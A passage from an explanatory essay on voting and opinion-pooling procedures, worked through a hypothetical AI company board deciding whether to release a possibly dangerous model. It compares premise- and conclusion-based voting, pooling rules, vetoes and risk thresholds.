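| Only one | Release | 89% | 96% |
| Neither | Release | 98% | More than 99% |

Some of the correct decisions to release are lucky. A director who wrongly thinks the danger is small and wrongly accepts the prohibition will still vote to release a dangerous model whose benefits justify the risk. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also ask how often each procedure is right for the right reasons. This requires a majority to be right about each premise under the premise-based procedure, and most members to be individually right about both premises under the conclusion-based procedure. The premise-based procedure meets this test 76% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 48%, whichever claims are true. The premise-based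 procedure always does at least as well on this test, because the majority that is right about P need not be the same people as the majority that is right about Q.

If only the decision matters, the better procedure depends on how likely the premises are to be true. If each premise has a 50% chance of being true, the premise-based procedure is right about 88% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure about 85%. If each has a 20% chance, the conclusion-based procedure is slightly more accurate, at about 97% compared with 95%. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that the conclusion-based procedure generally does comparatively better when the premises are unlikely, the group is small and its members are not very reliable.

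List objects to relying on a single such accuracy figure. He compares it with a medical test that always comes back negative, which is nearly always right about a rare disease but never detects it. Here, if each premise has a one-in-five chance of being true, both are true only 4% of the time, so a board that released every model without reviewing it would be right 96% of the time. We should therefore compare the two kinds of mistake separately, and the procedures differ greatly on wrongful releases. When both premises are true, the conclusion-based procedure releases the model more than half the time. Adding more directors of the same quality would make these wrongful releases more frequent, because each director has slightly less than an even chance of voting to hold.

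### What the accuracy figures assume

These calculations assume that Q is either true or false. List points out that some philosophers regard ethical claims as expressions of attitude, which are neither true nor false. On that view, it makes no sense to say that a member has a 0.7 chance of being right about Q. Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that sometimes the right decision is whatever a fair procedure produces, but reply that outvoted members often think the majority made a mistake, not only that they themselves had lost.

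Even if Q has a correct answer, nobody can measure how reliably the directors find it. The company could compare their past judgments about danger with later test results and incidents, but it has no similar record for moral judgments. The directors might even do worse than chance, perhaps because the company recruits people who already approve of its business, and neither procedure can make up for that. If each director had only a 40% chance of being right about Q, and both claims were true, the premise-based procedure would correctly hold the release only about 25% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure about 10%.

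The independence assumption is also doubtful, since all seven directors rely on much the same staff report. Suppose the report leads them all to the same view of P, which has a 0.7 chance of being right, while their views of Q still vary. The two procedures then always agree, and if both claims are true, each leads the board to the correct decision, holding the release, about 61% of the time. The premise-based procedure's advantage therefore depends on directors forming their own views of the danger. A company that wanted this advantage could let some directors question the testers directly, or commission a second, outside report.

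### When honest voting is safe

The calculations also assume that directors vote honestly, but the premise-based procedure gives some of them a reason not to. Director 3 accepts Q but wants to release the model. As shown earlier, the company would release it if she voted against Q, so she can get the outcome she wants by voting against her own belief. Director 4 could do the same.

Whether directors would be tempted to vote dishonestly depends on what they care about. Dietrich and List distinguish *outcome-oriented* voters, who care only that the group reaches the conclusion they think correct, from *reason-oriented* voters, who care only that the group's views of the premises match their own. They prove that under the premise-based procedure, outcome-oriented voters can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly, but reason-oriented voters never can. Under the conclusion-based procedure, neither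 kind can gain by doing so.

They also prove that if everyone is outcome-oriented and votes strategically, the two procedures lead to the same conclusion. Each voter's best strategy under the premise-based procedure is to support every premise if she accepts the conclusion and oppose every premise if she rejects it. Directors 1 and 2 would vote for both P and Q, while the other five would vote against both. The company would release the model, exactly as if the board had voted on R. But the minutes would record that the board decided, by five votes to two in each case, that there was no serious risk and that benefits could justify one. Most directors believe the opposite on both points, so these reasons would mislead a regulator, who would be better off with none.

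Dietrich and List show that a rule is immune to such manipulation only if the board's view of each claim depends solely on the votes about that claim, and extra support for a claim never causes the board to reject it. Quota rules are immune but leave some claims undecided, while the sequential and distance-based rules are not immune. If the members must also vote on how the premises connect to the conclusion, they prove that the only immune rule is dictatorship, provided that the board must always reach a complete and consistent set of views and could accept or reject any claim depending on the votes. The seven directors agree on the connection, so the unanimity rule described earlier would also be immune, but it still has the drawbacks noted there.

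These results assume that voters want the group to adopt the judgments they believe. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company's owner who believes that carbon emissions cause global warming but does not want a group to accept this, because the group would then raise her taxes. Similarly, a director with a large shareholding might think that the company ought to hold back a release and still vote to go ahead. Neither voting on the premises nor voting on the conclusion would make her vote honestly.

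Discussion may reduce ordinary strategic voting, and List mentions two possible reasons: people who misrepresent their views in open debate risk being caught, and discussion may lead members to think more about the group's interests than their own. He adds that nobody knows how far a group can rely on either. A board can at least make insincerity harder by recording each director's vote on each premise and her reasons. If director 3 had defended Q when the company wrote its safety policy, her colleagues could ask why she now opposed it.

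### Who writes the list of premises

Someone can also change the result without voting, by rewording the premises. Suppose the company's lawyer replaces P and Q with one premise: "Releasing the model exposes the public to a serious risk that no benefit can justify." Only directors 1 and 2 accept this, so it fails five to two and the company releases the model. The directors' views and the premise-based procedure are the same as before, but combining two claims into one has reversed the decision.

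Splitting a claim has the opposite effect. Anyone who accepts a combined claim must accept each of its parts, so each part gets at least as much support as the whole. A drafter who wants to hold the release therefore has an incentive to split the case for holding it into as many claims as possible.

Splitting the case for *releasing* a model into separate votes can be dangerous for the same reason. List imagines the board of a space agency judging whether a shuttle is safe, which requires every component to work. The members may be good at sensing that something is wrong but bad at identifying the faulty part. Suppose our company's model is safe only if all three safeguards work. Of the seven directors, three think the first has failed, two suspect the second and two suspect the third. If the board votes on each safeguard, the first passes by four to three and the others by five to two, so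 the board would declare the model safe although every director thinks it is unsafe. The board should vote directly on whether the model is safe and keep the votes on individual safeguards as advice for the testers.

List does not think every relevant reason belongs on the agenda. He suggests that voting on a widely shared reason may make a decision more legitimate and stable, while voting on a divisive one may make it less so. Q is highly divisive, but leaving it out would hide the disagreement that matters most to the public, and directors who want to release dangerous models would have a strong incentive to call Q too divisive to discuss. The company could reduce the drafter's power by fixing a standard list of premises in its safety policy before anyone knows how a particular vote will go. It could also let any two directors add a claim or ask to split a combined one.

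### Facts for experts and values for the board

An appealing alternative is to let experts decide P and have the directors decide only Q. If the experts found a serious risk, the board would vote four to three for Q and hold back the release. If they found none, the company would release the model without settling Q. Either way, the board could not contradict itself, provided that directors 3 and 4 accepted the experts' finding as their own when they voted.

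The decision might also be more accurate. If three specialists were each right about P 90% of the time, independently, a majority of them would be right about 97% of the time, compared with 87% for the seven directors. If the directors voted on Q, the chance of being right about both claims would rise from 76% to 85%.

Separating the facts from the values is difficult. List notes that people disagree about which claims are factual, and that some critics would call even claims about the causes of global warming value-laden. If the seven directors had not already agreed on what "serious" means, experts who picked a risk threshold would be making part of the moral decision. So would experts who decided how much evidence to demand before reporting a danger, because the right amount depends on how bad it would be to miss one.

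The board can limit this problem by asking the experts for a probability and applying its own threshold. If the experts estimated a 0.3% chance of catastrophe, with a range from 0.05% to 1%, the directors would have to decide whether that was serious and how to treat the range. The directors should also control who chooses the experts. If executives who want to release the model appoint the panel, the panel may be no more independent than the staff report it replaces.

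Delegating Q as well would be harder to justify. Moral philosophers may know the arguments better than the directors, and the board should consult them. But they disagree about absolute prohibitions too, so whoever chose the philosophers could largely determine the answer.

### When a wrong release is worse than a wrong delay

The choice of procedure depends partly on how bad a wrong release is compared with a wrong delay. Suppose it is *L* times as bad. (An absolutist would reject this comparison, but a board choosing a procedure may still find it informative.) If seven directors are each right 70% of the time and each premise has an even chance of being true, the premise-based procedure does less expected harm whenever *L* is above about 0.54, so it is better even if a wrong delay is somewhat worse than a wrong release. If each premise has only a one-in-five chance of being true, the premise-based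 procedure does less expected harm only when *L* is above about 2.8. *L* could be far higher than that for a release that might kill very many people.

A board could instead keep the conclusion-based procedure but require fewer votes to hold a release. List notes that when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, a group may do better with a threshold above or below a simple majority. Suppose three votes out of seven were enough. If both premises were true, the company would correctly hold the release about 76% of the time, the same as under the premise-based procedure. If only one premise were true, it would correctly release the model about 83% of the time, compared with 89% under the premise-based procedure. The premise-based procedure therefore gives the same protection with fewer needless delays, as long as the directors are honest and independent.

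Strategic voting weakens this protection but does not remove it. Directors who want to hold the release accept both P and Q, so they have no reason to vote against either. If they are a majority, both premises pass however the others vote. If they are a minority, the others may be able to defeat a premise by voting dishonestly, but the company then does what it would have done under the conclusion-based procedure. So if P and Q are separate claims on a fixed list, the premise-based procedure is never more likely than the conclusion-based one to release a dangerous model. Its worst failing is that it may leave a false record of the board's reasons.

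The conclusion-based procedure is still better for some decisions. It is quicker, which matters in an emergency. It is also safer when the premises are all the things that must go right, as with the space shuttle. And it avoids committing the company to a moral principle on the basis of one vote, which matters to directors who expect many later decisions to depend on Q.

The distance-based rule doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. It overturned Q because the vote was close, and would have done so whether the model threatened ten people or a million. Voting in sequence is as cautious as the premise-based procedure if R comes last, but the order must be fixed in advance, since anyone who could move R earlier could get the model released.

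A straw vote works well for a dangerous release if the company withholds the model while the directors talk, because they can look for better evidence about P without exposing anyone to the danger. But patients who need the model have to wait, and directors who oppose the release could keep asking for more tests. The board should therefore set a date for the binding vote before discussion begins.

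## Combining directors' degrees of confidence in moral views

A vote on Q counts a director who is 51% sure of it the same as one who is 99% sure. If four directors have credence 0.51 in Q and the other three have 0.02, Q passes by four to three, although the average credence is 0.3. A board that collects credences can see this difference, and it can also avoid the contradiction in the seven-director case.

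If each yes in that case counts as a credence of 1 and each no as a credence of 0, the averages are 5/7 for P, 4/7 for Q and 2/7 for R. Unlike the majority votes, these averages are consistent, because one person could coherently be 71% sure of P, 57% sure of Q and 29% sure that both are true. The contradiction returns only if the firm rounds each average to a yes or a no.

Dietrich and List explain why numbers help in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*. They require that the group's view of a claim depend only on its members' views of that claim, and that the group keep any view all its members share. Requirements of this kind lead to dictatorship when the judgments are yes-or-no, but to a weighted average when they are probabilities. However, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, report a result by Bradley and Wagner that dictatorship can return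 if every credence must come from a fixed scale, such as tenths from 0 to 1. So if directors mark their confidence from 0 to 10, the board should not restrict its own figure to that scale.

### What to ask a director

The board should ask directors about the facts and the ethics separately. It might first ask each director how likely the release is to cause a catastrophe within five years. It might then ask her to suppose the danger is serious and say how confident she is that no benefit could justify imposing it on people without their consent. The supposition keeps her doubts about the danger from lowering her stated confidence in the moral claim.

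Directors could easily misunderstand the moral question. A credence of 0.3 in Q means 30% confidence that an absolute prohibition is correct. A director who thinks consent matters a great deal but can be outweighed by a large enough benefit rejects Q and should report a low credence.

One common way to measure a person's credence in a claim is to ask what odds they would accept on a bet, but nobody could ever settle a bet on a moral claim. The board could instead ask a director whether she is more confident that the claim is true or that she would draw a red ball from an urn in which 60 of the 100 balls are red, then vary the number of red balls until she is equally confident of both.

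Directors rarely publish even their factual credences. Christiano's estimates of the risk of losing control over AI, 4% over one year and 15% over three, are an exception. They imply a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years, so he expects the danger to grow. The estimates do not refer to any particular model, so a board would have to estimate how much a release would add to the risk before using them to decide on it. Because they are factual rather than moral credences, they also leave his view of Q open.

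### Linear and geometric pooling

*Opinion pooling* turns several people's credences into one. Let *c*₁ to *c*₇ be the directors' credences in Q, and let *w*₁ to *w*₇ be weights that are never negative and add up to 1. *Linear pooling* takes the weighted average:

pooled credence = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*₇*c*₇.

*Geometric pooling* multiplies the credences after raising each to the power of its weight. It does this for Q and for the denial of Q, then rescales the two products so that they add up to 1:

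- *A* = *c*₁^*w*₁ × *c*₂^*w*₂ × … × *c*₇^*w*₇
- *B* = (1 − *c*₁)^*w*₁ × (1 − *c*₂)^*w*₂ × … × (1 − *c*₇)^*w*₇
- pooled credence = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

Suppose, as before, that the four absolutist directors have credence 0.9 in Q and the three balancing directors have 0.1. With equal weights, the linear pool is the average found earlier, about 0.56. For the geometric pool, *A* is about 0.351 and *B* is about 0.256, so the pooled credence is 0.351 / 0.607, or about 0.58.

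The rules give nearly the same result here, but they treat extreme opinions very differently. The next table shows what happens if director 7 lowers her credence and nobody else changes theirs.

| Director 7's credence in Q | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 0.001 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| One in a million | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.54 | 0 |

A single report of 0 makes *A* equal to 0, whatever the other six directors think. If another director reports 1, *B* is also 0 and the formula gives no result. Dietrich and List therefore define geometric pooling only for people who give every possibility some credence. A board could forbid reports of 0 and 1, but that would require a convinced absolutist to report a doubt she doesn't have. The limit the board chose would also affect the result, as the difference between 0.41 and 0.21 shows.

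### What each rule preserves

Dietrich and List set out the main theorem about linear pooling, which Aczél and Wagner published in 1980 and McConway in 1981. If there are more than two possible states of the world, weighted averages are the only rules that meet both requirements described above. The theorem applies to a board that pools its views on both P and Q, because these can be true or false in four combinations, but not to a board that considers Q alone, which has only two possible states.

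The theorem supports linear pooling for a board that wants to prevent manipulation of its agenda, because nobody can change the pooled credence in Q by adding or removing other claims. But each director's weight must then stay the same from claim to claim. The board can't give its engineers more influence over P and less over Q, because the pooled figures might no longer add up as probabilities should. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2014) develops an alternative in which a group first pools credences in basic claims, which then constrain its credences in the claims that depend on them. A board could pool its directors' credences in P and Q and derive its credence in R from the results.

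Linear pooling can also give different results from the same opinions and evidence, depending on whether the board pools before or after updating. Suppose an independent panel of ethicists rejects Q, and all seven directors agree that this was three times as likely if Q is false as if it is true. If the directors each update first, the 0.9s fall to 0.75 and the 0.1s to about 0.04, and the linear pool is 0.44. If the board pools first and then updates the result, 0.56 falls to 0.30.

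This difference could decide whether the firm releases the model. Suppose releasing it is worth 1 more than holding it if Q is false and 2 less if Q is true, so the firm should release it when the pooled credence in Q is below one-third. An executive who wanted the release would gain by withholding the panel's report until the directors had pooled their credences. Dietrich and List warn of this kind of manipulation. Geometric pooling prevents it because the result is about 0.31 whether the directors see the report before or after pooling.

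That advantage matters when all the directors have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. If each knows something the others don't, Dietrich and List recommend *multiplicative pooling*, which multiplies their credences. Suppose three directors each start with a credence of 0.5 in P, and each then sees a different, independent piece of evidence that raises it to 0.7. Averaging would still give 0.7, but the three pieces of evidence together justify a credence of about 0.93.

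| Rule | What it guarantees | When it is suitable | Result for Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The pooled credence in a claim depends only on the directors' credences in that claim | The aim is to represent directors fairly | 0.56 |
| Geometric | Shared evidence has the same effect before or after pooling | Directors have the same information | 0.58 |
| Multiplicative | One director's private evidence has the same effect as if the whole board learned it after pooling | Directors have separate information | 0.90 |

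The last figure assumes that everyone starts with a credence of 0.5. Three absolutist directors then cancel out the three balancing ones, and the fourth alone raises the board's credence to 0.9. This would make sense if each director's conviction were independent evidence about Q. But directors who have debated Q for months have heard much the same arguments, so geometric pooling seems better for the ethical question. Multiplicative pooling may be better for P if the directors have investigated it separately.

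### Whether 0.56 is the firm's doubt

No director has a credence near the pooled value of 0.56. Dietrich and List distinguish a *consensus*, in which everyone adopts the pooled credence as their own, from a *compromise*, in which they use it only when acting for the group. On this board the pooled credence could only be a compromise, because all seven directors are fairly sure of their opposing views.

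Writers on AI often overlook the distinction between one person's uncertainty and disagreement within a group. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, assume that a moral credence represents the share of people who endorse a theory, so a population split evenly between two theories gives each a credence of 0.5. They add that a credence may also represent one person's confidence. A machine that has to act may be able to treat the two alike, but an unsure person should respond to evidence differently than a divided group should.

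A single person with a credence of 0.56 would drop to 0.30 on hearing the ethics panel's verdict. A board whose members update separately and then average their credences would drop only to 0.44, because the absolutist directors are confident enough to discount much of the evidence. For the firm's credence to change as one person's would, the firm must either update the pooled figure itself or use geometric pooling.

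Hart (2017), in *Attitude Aggregation for Democratically Structured Groups*, describes how a firm could be in doubt even if none of its directors is. He imagines a rational steward whose only evidence is the honest testimony of the group's members, all of whom have equal standing. The group's attitude is whatever it would be rational for her to believe. If she heard four intelligent people defend Q and three reject it, she might well be unsure. Her credence in Q need not be 0.56, since it depends on how reliable she thinks people are about ethics. Hart allows that more than one credence may be rational, in which case the firm has a range of credences.

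The survey *Opinion Pooling* also discusses imprecise probabilities, which would let the firm report a range from 0.1 to 0.9 instead of a single number. The range represents the directors' disagreement more accurately, but it may not settle what the firm should do. In the earlier example, where the loss if Q is true was 5, the firm should release the model if its credence in Q is below one-sixth, and the range includes values on both sides of that threshold.

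So the figure of 0.56 starts as a summary of the directors' disagreement. By the test described earlier, it becomes the firm's own uncertainty only if the firm acts on it and can revise it in response to new arguments.

### Setting weights without a track record

The board can weight directors' confidence in P by their past performance, giving more influence to a director whose "5% risks" come true about 5% of the time than to one whose "5% risks" come true 25% of the time. It has no such record for Q. It could instead use training in ethics or the consistency of a director's past judgments, but trained ethicists also disagree with each other, and a fanatic's judgments can be perfectly consistent.

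The directors could also rate one another. Dietrich and List mention a theory of consensus by Lehrer and Wagner that uses linear pooling. In a simple version, each director assigns weights to everyone's judgment, including her own, and replaces her credence with the weighted average, and they all repeat this until they agree. Suppose the absolutist directors give 80% of their weight to their own camp, while the balancing directors give 95% to theirs. The balancing camp ends up with 80% of the total weight, and the pooled credence is 0.26. If both camps had kept 80% for themselves, it would have been 0.5. The method is therefore a bad way to settle a moral question, because it gives more weight to whichever side listens less.

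Equal weights avoid this and fit the directors' equal votes. They are not neutral, since they give the absolutist camp four-sevenths of the influence only because of who happens to sit on the board. But the exact weights may not matter. With a loss of 5 if Q is true, linear pooling favours release only if the four absolutist directors' combined weight is below one-twelfth, and geometric pooling only if it is below about 0.13. Directors who disagree about the right weights may still all accept that the combined weight should be above 0.13.

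Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's judgments can't replace moral reasoning and only moves it elsewhere, often where it is hard to see. They are discussing AI systems that take moral guidance from many people, but their argument also applies to boards, because someone must still decide whose views count, how to represent and weigh them, and which rule to combine them with.

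The choice of rule can change the result, for example when a system decides whether to remove the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl" from a social network. If the system counts the considerations in favour of each option, keeping the photograph wins by two to one. If it uses only the most decisive consideration for each option, both can come out negative, which leaves it with no preference.

A board that averages credences in Q has also taken moral positions, by giving each director one-seventh of the weight and deciding that wrongly imposing the risk is five times as bad as forgoing the benefits. Baum and Slavkovik want such assumptions to be explicit and open to challenge and revision, but they do not conclude that groups should stop combining judgments. For a board, this means publishing the weights and the score for the loss with the pooled figure, because 0.56 alone looks more objective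 than it is.

### When directors agree for opposite reasons

Pooling produces its strangest results when people disagree about the facts and the ethics at the same time. Imagine another board with only two directors, X and Y. They agree to hold a release if

200 × probability of catastrophe × credence in Q > 1.

The 200 represents how much worse it would be to cause a catastrophe in violation of Q than to lose the benefits of the release.

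| | Probability of catastrophe | Credence in Q | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 0.05 | 0.5 | Release |
| Y | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.19 | Release |
| Average of their inputs | 2.55% | 0.5 | 2.55 | Hold |

Both directors want to release the model, but if the board averages their answers to each question, it must hold it.

The economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that the problem extends beyond averaging. Suppose a group forms its probabilities only from its members' probabilities and its values only from their values, and keeps any probabilities they all share. If it also never chooses one option when everyone prefers another, its probabilities must always match those of one particular member. In the example, credence in Q acts as a value because it determines how bad each director thinks a catastrophe would be.

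The *Pareto principle* requires following unanimous preferences. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues against applying it to cases like this. He imagines a poor country considering a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they dislike their traditional way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The rest want the bridge because they love that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact. Mongin calls their agreement *spurious unanimity* because their reasons conflict.

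Mongin argues that an observer who follows the group's preference needs a reason to do so. A bare preference is not a reason, so the observer must look to the reasons people have for it. When these conflict, the observer needs a further principle to choose between them, and the group's agreement doesn't supply one. Mongin adds that spurious unanimity is no argument for the opposite choice either. X and Y's agreement therefore gives the board no extra reason to release the model, but this doesn't show that the board should hold it back.

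Mongin suggests that political scientists should worry about spurious majorities too. The five-to-two vote for release in the seven-director case is one.

Mongin notes that some economists respond to these impossibility results by giving up the Pareto principle, while others give up the requirement that the group maximise expected value as a rational individual would. Allowing for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves doesn't remove the difficulty. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces the impossibility results for that case to spurious unanimity as well.

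Berens and Chochua's *The Impartial Observer Under Uncertainty* avoids Mongin's impossibility result by never separating a person's beliefs from her values. An impartial observer imagines being each member of the group in turn, with that member's beliefs and preferences, and then combines the results. With equal weights on X and Y, this approach would average 0.5 and 0.19 to get 0.345, and the board would release the model. However, the firm would have no single estimate of the danger to give a regulator.

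Linear pooling gives the same answer if the board pools the directors' credences in the *combination* of a catastrophe and Q, instead of pooling the two separately. But although X and Y each treat the danger and the ethics as independent, the pooled credences then imply that a catastrophe is about one-fourteenth as likely if Q is true as if it is false. Dietrich and List point out that linear, geometric and multiplicative pooling can all fail to preserve independence, unless one person dictates the result. They also doubt that a group should always preserve it, since some independence is accidental. In this case it isn't accidental, because the truth of a moral principle cannot make a model safer.

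To see what is at stake, consider the four ways of combining one director's estimate of the danger with one director's credence in Q.

| | X's credence in Q (0.05) | Y's credence in Q (0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| **X's estimate of the danger (5%)** | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| **Y's estimate of the danger (0.1%)** | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The average of all four results is 2.55, the figure that favored holding. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that X is right about the danger and Y is right about the ethics. Averaging only the directors' own results, 0.5 and 0.19, ignores that possibility. It makes sense only if whoever is right about one question is also right about the other, and there is no reason to expect this. A director who is good at predicting what attackers will do may have poor moral judgment.

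The best argument for respecting the agreement is that X and Y must answer for the decision and both accept it. If they hold the model, patients may die because of a calculation that neither director could sincerely defend to the patients' families, since it is based on a set of views that neither of them has. This argument would be strong if only X and Y bore the risk, but they are imposing it on other people, who could fairly complain that each director relied on an assumption the other thought badly wrong.

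Geometric pooling doesn't resolve the dispute. Pooling the danger and the credence in Q separately gives about 0.72% and 0.5, for a result of 0.72, so the board releases the model. But if X's credence in Q were 0.099 and Y's estimate of the danger were 0.52%, X and Y would both still narrowly favour release, with results of about 0.99 each. The geometric pool would give 1.93, so the board would hold.

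A better response is to investigate the danger before relying on either the agreement or the average. If tests support Y's estimate of 0.1%, both directors will still want to release the model, and their agreement will no longer depend on a dispute about the facts. If tests support X's estimate of 5%, Y will want to hold it back, since she would do so at any risk above about 0.53%, and the board will be left with an open disagreement about Q.

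Agreement can mislead a board even when its members share the same values. Mongin considers a narrower principle, under which a group follows unanimous preferences only if its members also agree about the probabilities and values behind them. He rejects it because of cases like this one. Two people each draw a ball from an urn containing very few white balls, look at it in secret and put it back. Each is then asked whether they drew an odd or even number of white balls in total. Someone who drew a white ball will say the total is probably odd, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both say this, an observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is even and both are wrong.

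Pooling directors' probabilities can understate a danger when each director knows a different fact about it. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) uses Mongin and Pivato's name for this problem, "complementary ignorance". Suppose a catastrophe will happen if and only if a safeguard is broken and a hostile group is trying to exploit it, and these two conditions are independent, each with a 1% chance. One director has learned that the safeguard is broken, and another has learned about the group. Each director puts the danger at 1%, so linear and geometric pooling also give 1%, though together the two know enough to expect a catastrophe. The chair might notice that both estimates are a hundred times higher than the 0.01% that someone who knew neither fact would give.

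Mongin notes that the two people in the urn example would correct their mistake if they heard each other's answers, but he suspects that more complicated cases would take many rounds of exchange. A board should therefore collect directors' credences about the danger at least twice, have the directors explain their reasons in between, and pool only the final set.

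## Deciding when some directors accept no trade-offs and others weigh

A board can't use its directors' combined credences until it has decided how bad it would be to break an absolute prohibition. If it scores a violation as minus infinity, then, as with Doug's lie, even a tiny credence in Q would rule out every release that has any chance of carrying a serious risk.

An infinite penalty also makes all dangerous options look equally bad. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor with three medicines for a fatal disease. All three cure it but could kill the patient, with probabilities of 20%, 1% and one in a hundred million. The doctor should obviously choose the safest. But if a death scores minus infinity, each medicine has an expected score of minus infinity, and the doctor has no reason to prefer one to another. A board using the same score would have no reason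 to prefer a well-guarded release to a careless one.

A finite penalty avoids both problems but, contrary to Q, lets a large enough benefit outweigh the wrong. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, prefers it anyway, because he sees no clear evidence for the absolute view. If a breach that is sure to happen has weight *W*, he would give a breach with probability *p* the weight *p* × *W*. So if a sure breach is as bad as losing 100,000 lives, a 1% risk of one is as bad as losing 1,000, and the company may release a model that carries this risk if it would save 1,001. The absolutist directors might come to agree with him, but until they do, a board that uses a finite penalty has replaced their view with another.

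A very large finite penalty can still let a tiny minority decide. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot that must choose between two rooms. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian view that scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and 1% credence in a duty-based view that scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though the utilitarian view favours the left.

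One of their remedies is to choose the option with the highest *median* score, weighted by credence. When there are only two views, the board follows whichever has more than half the weight. If each director counts equally and everyone accepts P, the board would hold the release because four of the seven directors are absolutists, but it would release the model if one of those four changed her mind. Using the median prevents a small minority from deciding for the whole board, but still allows a bare majority to do so.

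### Majorities, vetoes and lotteries

A board could use a voting rule instead of trying to score the prohibition. The table applies four such rules to a direct vote on releasing the model, with five directors in favour and two opposed. The last two columns assume that each director independently has a 70% chance of being right about the release.

| Rule | Seven-director case | Chance of stopping a wrong release | Chance of allowing a right one |
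|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Release | 87% | 87% |
| Six votes needed to release | Hold | 99.6% | 33% |
| Any director may veto a release | Hold | 99.98% | 8% |
| Draw one director's ballot at random | Release with probability 5/7 | 70% | 70% |

Directors 1 and 2 can reasonably object to deciding by simple majority. In their view, people have a right not to be exposed to a catastrophe without their consent, and a majority of the board can't waive that right for them.

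If the company requires six votes to release, the other five can complain that two people have overruled them. The patients who die during the delay did not consent either. As with other high quotas, the result also depends on the default, which here is to hold.

One argument supports going further and giving every director a veto. Barrett and Schmidt find an early form of it in the work of the political philosophers John Rawls and Gerald Gaus. If, for any law, at least one reasonable person knows whether it is justified, then a government that enforces only laws no reasonable person rejects will never enforce an unjustified one. Similarly, if at least one director is always right, giving each a veto prevents every wrongful release.

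Barrett and Schmidt reply that this ignores the good laws a government would fail to pass and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The first problem could be large. In the table, a board with vetoes would approve only one in twelve of the models it ought to release. If release is right as often as it is wrong, the six-vote rule does less expected harm than a simple majority when a wrong release is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a wrong delay. A veto does better than the six-vote rule only when a wrong release is more than about 70 times as bad. A catastrophe could quite possibly be that bad, but a veto also lets any director who has misread the evidence or has a private reason to delay block a release alone.

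The lottery gives each camp a chance of winning in proportion to its size. It also gives directors no reason to vote dishonestly, because a ballot has no effect unless it is drawn. But it is a poor way to decide whether to risk a catastrophe. Suppose the release carries a 2% risk and everyone agrees that anything above 1% is serious. Before the draw, the public faces a risk of 5/7 × 2%, or about 1.4%, so holding the lottery already does what Q forbids. The balancing directors can object that patients might lose their treatment because of a draw unrelated to the merits of the release.

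### Agreeing on a risk threshold

A more promising approach is to agree on how much risk the prohibition allows. An absolutist who forbids every chance of harm rules out almost everything. Huemer points out that if the prohibition applies only when harm is certain, it will never stop a release. That leaves a risk threshold between these extremes, above which no benefit can justify a release.

With a threshold, the board decides in two steps. If the estimated risk is above the limit, the company holds the model and the directors don't discuss its benefits. If the risk is below the limit, the prohibition doesn't apply, and the directors weigh the benefits against the remaining danger. No benefit can override the absolutists' limit, and the directors who accept trade-offs can use their own method for the remaining cases.

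The directors still have to choose the number. Each could write down the highest risk she thinks the company should ever consider. If the absolutists write 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, and the balancing directors write 3%, 5% and 10%, the board could adopt the middle figure, 1%. Exaggerating would then be pointless, because if a director who wants 0.1% writes zero, or one who wants 10% writes 100%, the middle figure is still 1%.

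In the seven-director case, five directors believe the danger is above the limit, so the company would hold back the release. Directors 5, 6 and 7 lose this decision, but they might still agree to the limit beforehand if they expect most models to fall below it, because the absolutists will then stop opposing those models on principle.

It is less obvious how an absolutist can accept any limit above zero. One answer relies on the idea of consent in Q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that reasonable people often accept a small risk of severe harm for a minor benefit, such as cycling to a shop instead of walking. An absolutist could presume that people would agree to a very small risk if they gained from it too. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson similarly proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.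 For our company, this would mean that people in countries where nobody can afford the new medicines have a stronger complaint than the patients who will use them.

Theory does not supply the right number either. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives a threshold from a principle that almost everyone accepts, that you shouldn't choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of moral value and more likely to reach some. He imagines a man who wants to go to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. If he did promise, keeping his word is better than seeing any game, and breaking it is worse than missing any game. Once the probability that he promised reaches 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value, so he should paint.

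The 50% threshold is principled but far too high for a catastrophe. A company that relied on it alone would have no absolute objection to a release with a 40% chance of killing millions. A board therefore has to agree on a much lower limit, even though it cannot prove that limit correct. It needs one for practical reasons, much as a town needs a speed limit even if nobody can show that 30 is better than 31. But unlike drivers, the people endangered by the model had no part in setting the limit.

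### Ten small risks

Thresholds have a more serious problem. Suppose the limit is 1% and the company releases ten models, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Every release passes. But the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) illustrates the objection with two skiers. Each is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop a skier only by shooting him. Your moral theory allows you to kill someone who is doing this deliberately but never someone who is doing it by accident. Suppose you may shoot if the chance that you would kill an innocent person is below 10%, and each skier has an independent 7% chance of being innocent. You may then shoot either skier alone but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 13.5%.

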